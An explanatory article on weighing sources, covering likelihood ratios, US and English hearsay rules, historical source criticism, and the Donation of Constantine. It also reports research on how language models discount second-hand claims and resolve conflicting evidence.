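# Teaching language models to weigh sources the way courts and historians do

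## What it means to weigh a source

Weighing a source means deciding how much to believe a statement based on who made it, how they could have known, what they stood to gain by being believed, and whether anyone else independently confirms it. Courts do this under rules of evidence. Historians do it through source criticism, which examines a document's origin, authenticity, author, purpose and dependence on other documents. Probability theory explains much of why both practices work and some of the ways they go wrong.

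Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now have to weigh sources too. They learn from huge collections of text that mix court judgments with advertisements and forum gossip, and people ask them every day what is true. Researchers have begun to test whether these models can tell a good source from a poor one, and whether source quality affects their answers.

### Knowledge at second hand

People know most of what they know because somebody told them. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (1998) gave the example of a birthday in *The Epistemology of Testimony*. Nobody remembers the day of their own birth, so people learn the date from their parents and a birth certificate. They also learn from their parents that these are their parents. Philosophers call all such reports testimony, whether or not they are given in court.

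Whether a hearer should believe a claim depends partly on who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a fan who hears that the home team won last night, first from a friend with a record as a reliable sports reporter and then from a complete stranger. The fan has good grounds to believe the friend, but it is less clear whether the fan has good grounds to believe the stranger. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, since otherwise it would be reasonable to believe a random blogger. Their opponents, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless something counts against it. They argue that the reductionists demand too much, since a three-year-old learns from its parents without having had a chance to check their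 reliability, and a traveller who asks the way in a foreign town seems entitled to follow the answer. The two camps disagree mostly about what to do when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. They agree that a sign of unreliability removes the justification for belief if the hearer has no answer to it.

Language models depend on testimony even more heavily than people do. A person can look out of the window to see whether it is raining, but a model that learns from text learns about rain from what people wrote about it. Although many models now also process pictures or run calculations, most of the information they can give a user about history, law or medicine began as somebody's statement.

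Any statement raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what it claims, who claims it, and how it reached the reader. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer, draws on older credibility research that makes a similar distinction between message, source and medium, and also considers the recipient. The answers to the three questions can vary independently. A careful observer can report something hard to believe, and an accurate statement can lose a "not" when it is retold. A claim's provenance is the path it takes from the first observation to the text in front of the reader. The path starts at an evidence root, which is one original observation or record. It may then pass through relays, which repeat an earlier report without adding any observation of their own, so ten relays of one root still amount to one observation.

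### How much one report should count

Probability theory gives an exact answer to this, provided somebody can supply the inputs. Take a claim H and a report E that H is true. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the report would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

*likelihood ratio = P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)*

Here P(E | H) means the probability of E given that H is true. The ratio acts on odds, that is, on the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds form of Bayes' rule, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), is then

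*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

where the prior odds are the odds before the report came in and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The rule holds for any two rival hypotheses; a claim and its denial are the simplest pair.

Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true, so its prior odds are 1 to 9. A direct witness then reports that it is true. The witness would report this with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 9 gives even odds, which raises the claim's probability to 50%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The witness would report 90 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones as true, so half of those reports would be right.

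Answering 90% because the witness is right nine times in ten confuses the probability of the report given the claim with the probability of the claim given the report, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an expert who testifies that blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unconnected people would also match. A juror who makes this mistake concludes that the blood is 95% likely to be the defendant's. If the prior probability was 1%, the correct figure is about 17%.

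The ratio also shows which facts about a witness matter. Someone who would make the report with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim was true has a ratio of 1, so their report doesn't change the odds, however sincere they sound. Someone who notices only half of the true cases but raises a false alarm in just one of every hundred false ones has a ratio of 50, and their report would raise the probability of the same claim from 10% to about 85%.

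Many lawyers distrust this approach, and legal probabilism, the programme of analysing trials in such terms, remains a minority view among legal scholars. Their main complaint is that most evidence, such as a neighbour's word, lacks the population statistics that exist for blood types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that even where statistics exist, somebody has to choose the population, which could be the whole country, the town or, if the killing happened in a prison, the inmates. The legal scholar Ronald Allen adds a case that the ratio seems to get wrong. The prosecution says the accused drove to a certain town to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive is equally probable on both stories, so its ratio is 1, yet a court will hear about it. One reply is that courts also admit some evidence because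 it helps them follow the rest.

The damage to the weighing of sources looks limited. Probabilists treat the inputs as degrees of belief that should be based on the evidence, and they allow ranges where a single figure would be falsely precise. Even with rough inputs, the formula shows whether a fact about a source should raise or lower confidence in a claim, and it shows when two judgments cannot both be right.

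### The dam

Disputes seldom come with one witness whose error rates everybody knows. Suppose that a dam has failed, and that the claim in dispute is that its owner knew of cracks beforehand. The evidence is as follows:

- an engineer's inspection note, with a date on it;
- the owner's denial;
- an accusation by a rival contractor;
- articles in three newspapers, all of which carry one wire story (a report that a news agency supplies to many papers) quoting an unnamed employee.

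The claim concerns what the owner knew, which is a different matter from whether the cracks existed.

### Courts and historians

Anglo-American courts distinguish admissibility, which is whether evidence may be considered at all, from weight, which is how much it counts once admitted. Under the US *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), as amended to December 2024, the judge decides admissibility, and the parties may then give the jury evidence that bears on weight or credibility. To be relevant, evidence need only have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The legal scholar Richard Lempert read this as a likelihood ratio other than 1. If the blood at the scene is type A, and the accused and half the suspect population have type A, the match has a ratio of 2. If only a quarter of the suspects have it, the ratio is 4, and the match has more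 weight but is no more relevant, because relevance in law has no degrees. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, or if a specific rule bars it. The hearsay rule, for example, generally bars a statement made outside the hearing when a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. Jeremy Bentham thought nearly all such exclusion was a mistake because it hides facts from the people who must decide. Defenders of exclusion reply that jurors, and judges too, may overrate some kinds of evidence when they assess each item individually.

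Historians don't exclude sources in advance, but they question every statement in them. In their manual *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos complained that their colleagues had copied the courts by dividing witnesses into admissible and inadmissible, and then believed everything an admitted author said. They argued that a document is made up of separate statements, any of which may be false even if the others are true. In the record of a sale, the historian should examine the date, place, seller, buyer and price separately, and begin by distrusting all of them. They warned in particular against the word "authentic", because it describes a document's origin and not whether its contents are correct. The historian ends up with a set of statements, each rated on a scale from worthless through suspect to very probably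 true. Langlois and Seignobos did reject some statements outright, such as those of an author who could have had no information on the point, but only after asking what the author could have known.

### Where a language model meets sources

A language model encounters sources in two places, and the first is its training text. During training, the model predicts each next fragment of a text from what came before, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment more probable. Afterwards the model cannot consult the text itself, and the text's origin is usually lost too. A fact from a physics textbook and a rumour from a forum both become small changes to the same billions of numbers, with no label on either. Some information about origins survives, because writers often name their sources and a model can learn which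 newspaper tends to print what.

The other place is the documents a system fetches for a particular question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages related to the question and gives the model both the question and the passages, which the model uses to write its answer. Here the origin may be visible, because a passage can come with an address, an author and a date.

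Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic AI service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch. In one mode, the system drew on about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors. In the other, the model searched the open web. (The researchers call only the curated mode retrieval-augmented generation, though both modes fit the definition above.) Expert reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, or 35%, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date, but those articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and frequently did not cover the question. Someone still has to judge the documents a system retrieves. The reader is worse placed to do this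 than a search engine user, who at least sees a list of links, because a single composed answer can hide where each part came from.

Fact verification is the research task of judging whether collected evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the wider field, describes fact-checking methods as verifying content against reliable sources such as research studies and encyclopedias, and lists methods that rate the origin of information as a separate family. A program that checks a claim against "reliable" sources therefore depends on somebody having already weighed them, and evidence of mixed quality makes its verdict less reliable.

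A knowledge conflict is a disagreement among the documents given to a model, or between them and what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) follows a common classification that also counts disagreements within the model's own memory:

| Conflict | What disagrees | A typical cause or sign |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory | a supplied document and what the model learned | the facts changed after training |
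| Inter-context | the supplied documents themselves | retrieval brings in noisy or misinformed pages |
| Intra-memory | different parts of what the model learned | the answer changes when the user rephrases the question |

*Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflicts between a document and a model's memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes conflicts within the model's memory mainly to conflicting information in the training data. Losing track of where information came from does the most harm in this second kind of conflict, because the model has learned both versions and has little to indicate which came from the better source.

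Some disagreements between sources do not require choosing which one to believe. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts among supplied texts into six types, and misinformation is only one of them; the others are inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Two population figures for one city, for example, may be for different years. Langlois and Seignobos similarly advised historians to check that two statements concern the same moment, place and persons before treating them as contradictory. The seven models in the 2026 study still fell short on a dataset of 5,781 samples, and they consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the text, although order has no bearing on reliability.

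Measures of how models handle conflicting evidence can also ignore the reliability of sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), one such measure, gives a conspiracy website the same weight as an authoritative reference. In a preliminary trial, its developers had a model rate the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19, too small a gain to show much about whether the ratings helped.

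Showing a model where a claim comes from helps only if it changes the model's answer, and a model can recognise the better source without giving it more weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other and one has a better record of past accuracy. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. When asked directly which source was more reliable, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, picked the right one 99.5% of the time, yet the swap shifted its choices between the two accounts by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol recognised the better source every time, and its choices shifted by the full 100 points. The scenarios have no built-in correct answer, so these shifts don't measure accuracy. But when nothing else separates two sources, the odds form of Bayes' rule favours the one with the better record,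 so a reader who follows it will switch to the other account when the records are swapped.

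## Tracing a claim back to its origin

A source's record of accuracy helps readers judge a claim only if they know where the claim originated. Much of what people read is secondhand, and the named author may be the last of many people to repeat it. Lawyers and historians both try to trace a claim to whoever first saw or recorded what it describes, and both have rules for what to do when they can't.

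### What counts as hearsay

Under Rule 801(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed by the House Judiciary Committee, a statement is hearsay if the person who made it (the declarant) did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Conduct also counts as a statement if the person meant it as one, such as pointing at a suspect in a line-up. Opening an umbrella is fair evidence of rain, but it isn't a statement because the person isn't trying to tell anyone anything.

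Whether a statement is hearsay often depends on why a party offers it. Suppose the engineer's note about the dam reads "cracks in the east wall". If a party offers it to prove that the wall had cracks, the note is hearsay, because the court would be relying on the accuracy and honesty of an engineer who isn't there to answer questions. If the party offers it only to show that the owner had received a warning, it isn't hearsay. A warning puts the owner on notice whether or not the engineer was right, so the court needs to know only that the note reached the owner. This use of the note is especially valuable here because the dispute is about what the owner knew.

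*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) includes the rule drafters' notes, which cite a real case of the same kind. A car dealer contended that the manufacturer had cancelled its franchise because the dealer refused to finance sales through a company affiliated with the manufacturer. The manufacturer offered customers' letters of complaint as evidence of its real reason. Those letters could explain the cancellation even if every customer was mistaken, so they were not hearsay.

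Rule 801(d) excludes some statements from the definition even though they meet both conditions. It exempts a party's own statements when the other side offers them against that party, and some earlier statements by a witness who is now in court. Under the old text, when a witness contradicted an earlier account, the jury could treat that account as proof only if the witness had given it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or similar proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), called this exemption "very limited" and recommended an amendment, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April, effective 1 December 2026. The new text drops the perjury requirement, so a contradictory remark to a colleague also qualifies, as long as the witness is in court and the other side can ask about it. A 2024 amendment,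 summarised in *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, requires a party to let the witness explain or deny an inconsistent statement before introducing outside evidence of it, unless the judge orders otherwise.

### Why it matters that the speaker is absent

The drafters listed perception, memory and narration as the three things that can go wrong in any testimony. The engineer may have mistaken a water stain for a crack, remembered the wrong wall, or written "east" for "west". Many lawyers add sincerity, since the engineer may have lied. The drafters thought sincerity was just an aspect of the other three, but it seems worth keeping separate, because a check that catches an honest mistake may not catch a lie.

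A witness in the courtroom can go wrong in all the same ways. The courtroom adds an oath, the witness's physical presence before the people who will decide, and cross-examination by the other side. The drafters were surprisingly modest about all three. They allowed that the oath was perhaps less effective than it used to be, and wrote that a witness's manner "traditionally has been believed" to offer clues. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The drafters remarked that not everyone might agree, and described its power to expose errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope". They also conceded that much evidence given without these conditions may be better than much given with them.

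Through cross-examination, the hearer learns more about the engineer's error rates, though it can't improve what the engineer saw. If the inspection turns out to have taken place at dusk, from the far bank, the chance of a false alarm goes up and the likelihood ratio comes down. Someone who has only the note has to guess how reliable such notes usually are.

### Exceptions, and hearsay inside hearsay

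US law generally excludes hearsay but admits much of it when the circumstances give some reason for trust. Several exceptions in Rule 803 depend on timing. One covers a description of an event given during it or immediately afterwards, when memory has had little time to fail. Another covers what people say about a startling event while still under the stress of it, on the theory that they have had no chance to make anything up. Neither exception does much to guard against errors in perception, and a frightened person may well see less accurately than a calm one.

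A party that wanted to use the engineer's note to prove the cracks would need the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness must show all this, unless a formal certificate does. The other side can still keep the note out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. A weekly inspection log easily qualifies, but a single memo that the engineer wrote the day after the dam failed probably doesn't, even if it was put in the same folder.

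Other exceptions apply only if the declarant is unavailable. They include certain statements by people who believed they were about to die, and statements so damaging to the declarant's own interests that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. Rule 807 is a catch-all for hearsay that fits none of the listed exceptions but has "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" and is the best evidence on the point that the party can reasonably get. The judge considers the circumstances of the statement and any evidence that supports it, so deciding whether to admit the statement is very close to deciding how much weight it deserves.

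Second-hand reports often have several layers, and Rule 805 admits hearsay within hearsay only if each layer qualifies separately. If the unnamed employee in the newspaper story about the dam worked for the owner, the employee's remark might be admissible under Rule 801(d)(2), which exempts what a party's employee said about a matter within the job, while still employed, when the other side offers it against that party. But the article is itself the reporter's out-of-court statement about what the employee said. Calling the reporter as a witness would remove that layer. The anonymity is a harder problem, because under the rule the remark cannot by itself establish that the speaker was an employee, so the party offering it would need other evidence.

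### Whether a document is what it appears to be

All of this assumes that the engineer wrote the note. Rule 901 requires a party to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party claims. This is a fairly low bar, because the judge needs to think only that a reasonable jury could find the note genuine. The evidence could come from a colleague who saw the engineer write it or from someone who already knew the handwriting. A document also meets the standard if it is at least 20 years old, does not look suspicious and was in a place where a genuine one would probably be.

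Convincing fabrications have become easy to make, and rule-makers have begun to wonder whether the standard for authenticating evidence is now too low. Papers that the U.S. Courts (2026) published for the evidence committee's May meeting include a draft Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes, though the committee had not approved it.

Historians trace a document's origin through what they call external criticism. They establish who wrote it, when and where, and whether the text has been altered, before asking whether the author was right. A famous example is Lorenzo Valla's 1440 attack on the Donation of Constantine. The document purports to record the emperor Constantine, early in the fourth century, giving Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western half of the empire, and popes had used it to support their claims to worldly power. Valla, an expert in Latin, noticed that the text lists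 "satraps" among Rome's dignitaries, although Romans of Constantine's day did not use this title for Persian governors for their own officials. The text also names Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch, although in a later passage Constantine has yet to build the city. Valla also asked why there was no sign that Sylvester had ever taken possession of what he was given. Scholars now usually date the forgery to the eighth century.

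Valla worked for Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples, so he had good reason to want the document to be false. His motive mattered little, because his readers could check the Latin for themselves. The same kind of test works on the engineer's note. The date at the top is only the writer's claim. If the note mentions a repair that took place a month later, someone wrote at least part of it after that date.

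Even a forgery can be useful to a historian. In his 1889 textbook *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode*, Ernst Bernheim distinguished remains, which are left over directly from events, from tradition, which is what people reported about events. The Donation is worthless as tradition about Constantine, but as a remain of the period that produced it, it is good evidence of what somebody then wanted the pope to own. Lawyers make a similar distinction between the two uses of the engineer's note, which is a remain when used to prove that a warning existed and a report when used to prove that there were cracks.

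Historians, like courts, value nearness to the event, but a document written soon after an event can still be second-hand. Langlois and Seignobos gave the example of a general describing a battle he has just commanded. Most of his account comes from officers' reports, because nobody can watch a whole battlefield. They argued that such a writer only transmits information, and that the historian has to trace it back from one informant to the next until reaching the person who made the observation. They recognized that this search usually ends at someone whose name nobody recorded.

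### What each retelling costs

A little arithmetic shows why the search is worth the trouble. Suppose the claim is a plain yes or no. Each teller passes on what they saw or heard correctly nine times in ten and reverses it the tenth time, and their mistakes are independent of one another. With one teller the likelihood ratio is 9, as for the direct witness in the earlier example. With two tellers, the final report is right if both were right or if both were wrong, since two reversals cancel out:

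*0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82*

The ratio is then 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6. A third teller lowers the chance of a correct report to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756 and the ratio to 3.1. For *n* tellers the chance is (1 + 0.8ⁿ) ÷ 2, which approaches 0.5 as *n* grows.

| Tellers | Chance that the final report is right | Likelihood ratio | A claim that started at 10% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 | 50% |
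| 2 | 82% | 4.6 | 34% |
| 3 | 76% | 3.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.2 | 12% |

A chain can never have a higher ratio than its weakest link, so a careless relay can greatly weaken an excellent observer's evidence. The earlier witness with a ratio of 50 reports half of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. If a 90% relay passes on what that witness says, the reader hears "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, nearly all of it from the relay's own mistakes. The ratio drops from 50 to about 4.6. Finding the witness's original statement would restore it to 50.

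The 90% figure is invented, and real retellings are less regular. People rarely turn a "yes" into a "no". More often they drop a qualification, so that "the owner may have heard about it" becomes "the owner knew". Errors of this sort all make the claim sound more certain, so they never cancel out. A step that copies the words exactly adds no error, and ten photocopies of a letter are as good as one. Langlois and Seignobos argued that writing fixes a statement, whereas each person who passes it on by word of mouth alters it a little, in ways that nobody can afterwards measure or correct. The length of a chain therefore matters less than how many times somebody had to remember or rephrase the claim.

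In the dam case, the three newspapers printed the wire story unchanged, so they add almost no error. Errors are more likely to have entered earlier. If the employee was in the room when the owner read the engineer's note, the claim passed through two tellers, the employee and the reporter, and the invented figures give a ratio of 4.6. If the employee heard it from a colleague who was in the room, there are three tellers and the ratio is 3.1. A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely should use about 3.7. Because the story doesn't name the employee, the reader probably can't find out which is true, or rule out that the employee was repeating a rumour that had been going round the site for weeks.

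### A checklist from English law

England and Wales have largely stopped excluding hearsay in civil cases. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, courts admit it and then decide how much weight to give it. Section 4, *Considerations relevant to weighing of hearsay evidence*, lists six factors they may consider, which also seem well suited to judging newspaper reports. Here is the list, with the unnamed employee as the test case.

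| The court may consider whether | The unnamed employee |
|---|---|
| the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker as a witness | The reporter presumably knows who it is. A party that could have called the employee, and didn't try, invites suspicion. |
| the speaker made the statement at the time of the events | If the employee spoke only after the dam failed, hindsight may have coloured the account. |
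| the evidence involves multiple hearsay | Yes, at least employee to reporter to printed page. |
| anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | Nobody can tell without knowing who the employee is. A grievance and a fear of being blamed are both possible. |
| the statement was an edited account, or made in collaboration or for a particular purpose | The reporter chose the quotation, and an editor may have cut it. |
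| the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of its weight | Anonymity may protect the employee's job. It also stops anyone from checking, so it matters who asked for it. |

The question about motive covers "any person involved", so it applies to the people who passed the statement on as well as the person who first made it. The last consideration on the list concerns the party who brings the evidence, since a litigant who offers a second-hand version when a first-hand one was available may be hiding something that the first-hand version would reveal.

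The section doesn't assign numerical weights to the six considerations or rank them, and the court must also consider any other circumstance that bears on reliability. That general duty has to cover whether the speaker was competent to judge and had been right before, because none of the six considerations mentions either. The phrase "weight (if any)" allows the judge to give a statement no weight at all, but a single weakness need not lead to that result. A note made at the time by an honest clerk who has since died would do well on nearly all of the considerations.

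### Whether models notice a second-hand claim

Researchers first tested language models on hearsay as a classification problem. LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks that Neel Guha and colleagues published in 2023, includes one in which the model reads a short description of a piece of evidence and the issue it is meant to settle, then answers whether the evidence is hearsay. The cases cover ordinary hearsay, statements made in court, conduct not meant as an assertion, and statements offered for some purpose other than their truth.

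A model that does well on this task can apply a definition, which has some use to a lawyer, but its score is little evidence of how well it weighs sources. A ship's log and a drunken rumour are both hearsay if a party offers them for their truth, so the correct answer for both is "yes". A model could score full marks and still believe the two equally, and one that got the umbrella example wrong could still be sensibly wary of rumours. The task also leaves out the exceptions to the hearsay rule, where the law comes closest to separating good hearsay from bad.

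*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) came closer to measuring how models weigh sources. The study used up to 240 everyday situations, each with a statement to judge, one piece of extra information that should make the statement more likely, and one that should make it less likely. Models estimated the statement's probability without the extra information and, in separate calls, with it. The prompts introduced the extra information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and were otherwise identical.

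Jhang ran 15 configurations, each a particular model run in a particular way. With the "learned" wording, all of them moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. With "someone said", the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. The study did not establish a reduction for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B. So most of these models respond less to a claim when it is second-hand, at least by a little.

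The study can't show whether they discount it enough, because the dataset records only which way each sentence should push the answer, with no human probabilities to compare against. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 5.4 of its 25.3 points of movement, or about a fifth. Suppose a reader fully believes whatever it has "learned", and an anonymous remark matters to it only through the chance that the remark is true. To lose just a fifth of the movement, that reader would have to think the remark roughly 80% likely to be true, or more. That may be reasonable for small talk about what is happening in a photograph, which is roughly what the dataset contains, but it would be a generous estimate for an unnamed employee's claim in a lawsuit.

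The "someone said" wording also made models more likely to update in the wrong direction in the seven configurations for which Jhang compared the rates, which simple discounting would not produce. Such reversals rose from 16% of updates to 22% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 5% to 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. An extreme example comes from a different configuration. The situation described two college football players in a game, and the extra sentence was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's probability for the statement in question fell from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but rose to 100% when "someone said" it. Ignoring the absurd remark would have left the probability at 80%, but the model treated it as evidence for the opposite, as if the remark's likelihood ratio were below 1.

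Jhang suggests that models may have picked up a habit from conversation, where adding "someone said" often signals doubt. Or the model may be reasoning about the fact that somebody spoke rather than about what they said. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It used one wording for each version, and "learned" implies that the information is true, so the gap reflects both phrases. The effect also differed between models. In OLMo-2-7B it appeared almost entirely with supporting information, which moved the answer by 14.4 points when stated and 4.7 when reported. In GPT-6.1 Sol it appeared mainly with information against the statement, which moved the answer by 24.7 points when stated and 16.5 when reported.

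Some models may respond to hearsay by becoming less certain, as well as by changing their estimates less. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash spread theirs 6% to 11% more widely after a report than after the same sentence stated as fact. Two small models run locally, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, did not. Jhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and the differences are small in absolute terms.

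Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense suffixes, depending partly on how they know about an event. Traditional grammars link *-DI* with events that the speaker witnessed or vouches for, and *-mIş* with events that the speaker inferred or heard about. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". Other sentences cited a less dependable source, such as the lady next door. People used *-DI* in 48.5% of their answers when the source was trustworthy and 36.5% when it wasn't, while *-mIş* rose from 23.1% to 33.9%. The traditional account doesn't predict this difference, because every sentence reported what somebody else had said.

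The ten models in the study, most of them small and several specially trained on Turkish, followed this pattern inconsistently at best. When they had to fill the gap freely, many failed to produce a usable verb. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human pattern. Among its usable answers, the share with *-DI* was 9.6 points higher for trustworthy sources, and 13.4 points higher for them when the instructions asked for a past tense. For Orbita, a Turkish model, the share was 14 points lower for trustworthy sources on the free version. When Karakaş and Şimşek offered both forms and asked for a choice, most models showed a slight preference in the same direction as humans, but no model's effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The suffix is also only an indirect sign of belief, because it shows how firmly a speaker commits to a report. A model that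 handles Turkish verbs badly might still rate the municipality as more trustworthy than the neighbour if asked directly.

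## Judging a source's competence and track record

A reader who has traced the claim about the dam back to the engineer still needs to know whether the engineer could recognise a crack and how often the engineer's earlier findings proved right. Courts ask mostly about ability, because they rarely have a count of a witness's past successes and failures. Researchers who test language models can invent such a count or use published ratings of news outlets, so their experiments mostly concern track records.

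### How a witness can go wrong

The evidence scholar David Schum, in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), divided a witness's credibility into three attributes:

- Observational accuracy is how good the evidence of the witness's senses was, given their eyesight, the light and the distance.
- Objectivity is whether the witness formed a belief from that evidence, and not from what they expected or hoped to see.
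- Veracity is whether the witness believes what they are now reporting.

Suppose an engineer reports cracks in the east wall of a dam. If the engineer inspected it at dusk, the report may lack observational accuracy. If the engineer has warned about that wall for years, they may see a crack in any dark line, which is a failure of objectivity. If they saw a sound wall and reported cracks anyway, they lack veracity.

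Schum kept competence separate from all of these. A competent source had access to the event and understood it. An honest clerk with excellent eyesight might see a crack and mistake it for a construction joint.

Even a first-hand report depends on several steps, and the chance of error grows with each one, much as it does when a claim passes from person to person.

### What courts ask

Almost anyone may testify in a US federal court. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (House Judiciary Committee edition) requires an ordinary witness to have personal knowledge of the matter, but the witness's own testimony can establish it. This standard is as low as the one for authenticating a document. Most doubts about a witness's ability therefore affect the weight of the testimony, and lawyers raise them by impeaching the witness, or attacking the witness's credibility. Rule 607 allows any party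 to do this, including the one that called the witness.

A lawyer who attacks a witness's capacity asks about eyesight, drink, distance, distraction or memory. The Rules have no separate provision for this, but courts allow it because it is plainly relevant. These questions mostly test observational accuracy. Bias, another ground for attacking a witness, bears on veracity and objectivity.

Under Rule 608, attacks on a witness's character concern truthfulness. A second witness may testify that the first has a reputation for lying, or is a liar in their own opinion. A lawyer may offer evidence of the first witness's truthful character only after somebody has attacked it. On cross-examination, the judge may also let a lawyer ask about specific past conduct that bears on truthfulness, such as a false entry on a job application. If the witness denies it, the lawyer generally can't bring in other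 evidence to prove it. This saves the court from holding a small trial about every old lie, but jurors seldom see anything like a full record of when the witness told the truth.

Under Rule 609, a court must admit a witness's conviction for a crime that involved a dishonest act or false statement, subject to limits on old convictions. Admitting convictions for other serious crimes, such as assault, is more controversial. When the witness is the defendant, the judge may admit such a conviction only if its value as evidence of the defendant's truthfulness outweighs its prejudicial effect.

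The legal scholar Richard Friedman argued in 1991 that a defendant's prior conviction is little help in judging whether their denial is true. Guilty and innocent defendants will both usually deny the crime, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 even before jurors hear about the conviction. The conviction therefore can't make the denial much less credible, but jurors may infer from it that the defendant committed this crime too.

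In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended final approval of an amendment that would make such convictions harder to use against defendants. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) supported the amendment but argued that it should go further, because past convictions are not uniquely informative about credibility. NACDL would have judges assess the conduct behind a conviction under the ordinary test in Rule 608. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the proposal ran into trouble when the executive arm of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, intervened and the Justice Department withdrew its support.

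Under Rule 613, a lawyer can also confront a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. If the engineer wrote "cracks" in March and testifies that the wall was sound, at least one of the statements is wrong. The contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which one, or whether the engineer lied, forgot or changed their mind after a second look. But it is a reason to trust the engineer less, even if nobody knows the state of the wall.

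### What courts ask of experts

Experts may give opinions about things they never saw, so courts check them more closely before they testify. Rule 702 requires an expert to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Since an amendment in 2023, it has stated expressly that the party calling the expert must show four further things to be more likely than not:

- the expertise will help the jury or judge;
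- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions a judge might ask about a scientific method, including whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is and whether the field generally accepts it. Six years later, in a case about an engineer's analysis of a burst tyre, the court held that the judge's duty to check reliability also covers technical experts of all kinds.

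The error rate is the closest thing in these rules to a track record, but it describes the method, not the expert using it. A technique that finds 95% of cracks in trials may do much worse when someone skips a step, which is why Rule 702 also covers how the expert applied it. Qualifications are also specific to a subject, so an expert on concrete is no better than anyone else at judging whether the owner read his post.

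### What historians ask

Langlois and Seignobos told historians to examine an author's good faith and accuracy separately, which roughly matches Schum's division between veracity and his other two attributes, objectivity and observational sensitivity. To test accuracy, they asked whether the author was well placed to observe, whether a prejudice or fixed idea had distorted the observation, and whether the author had bothered to look.

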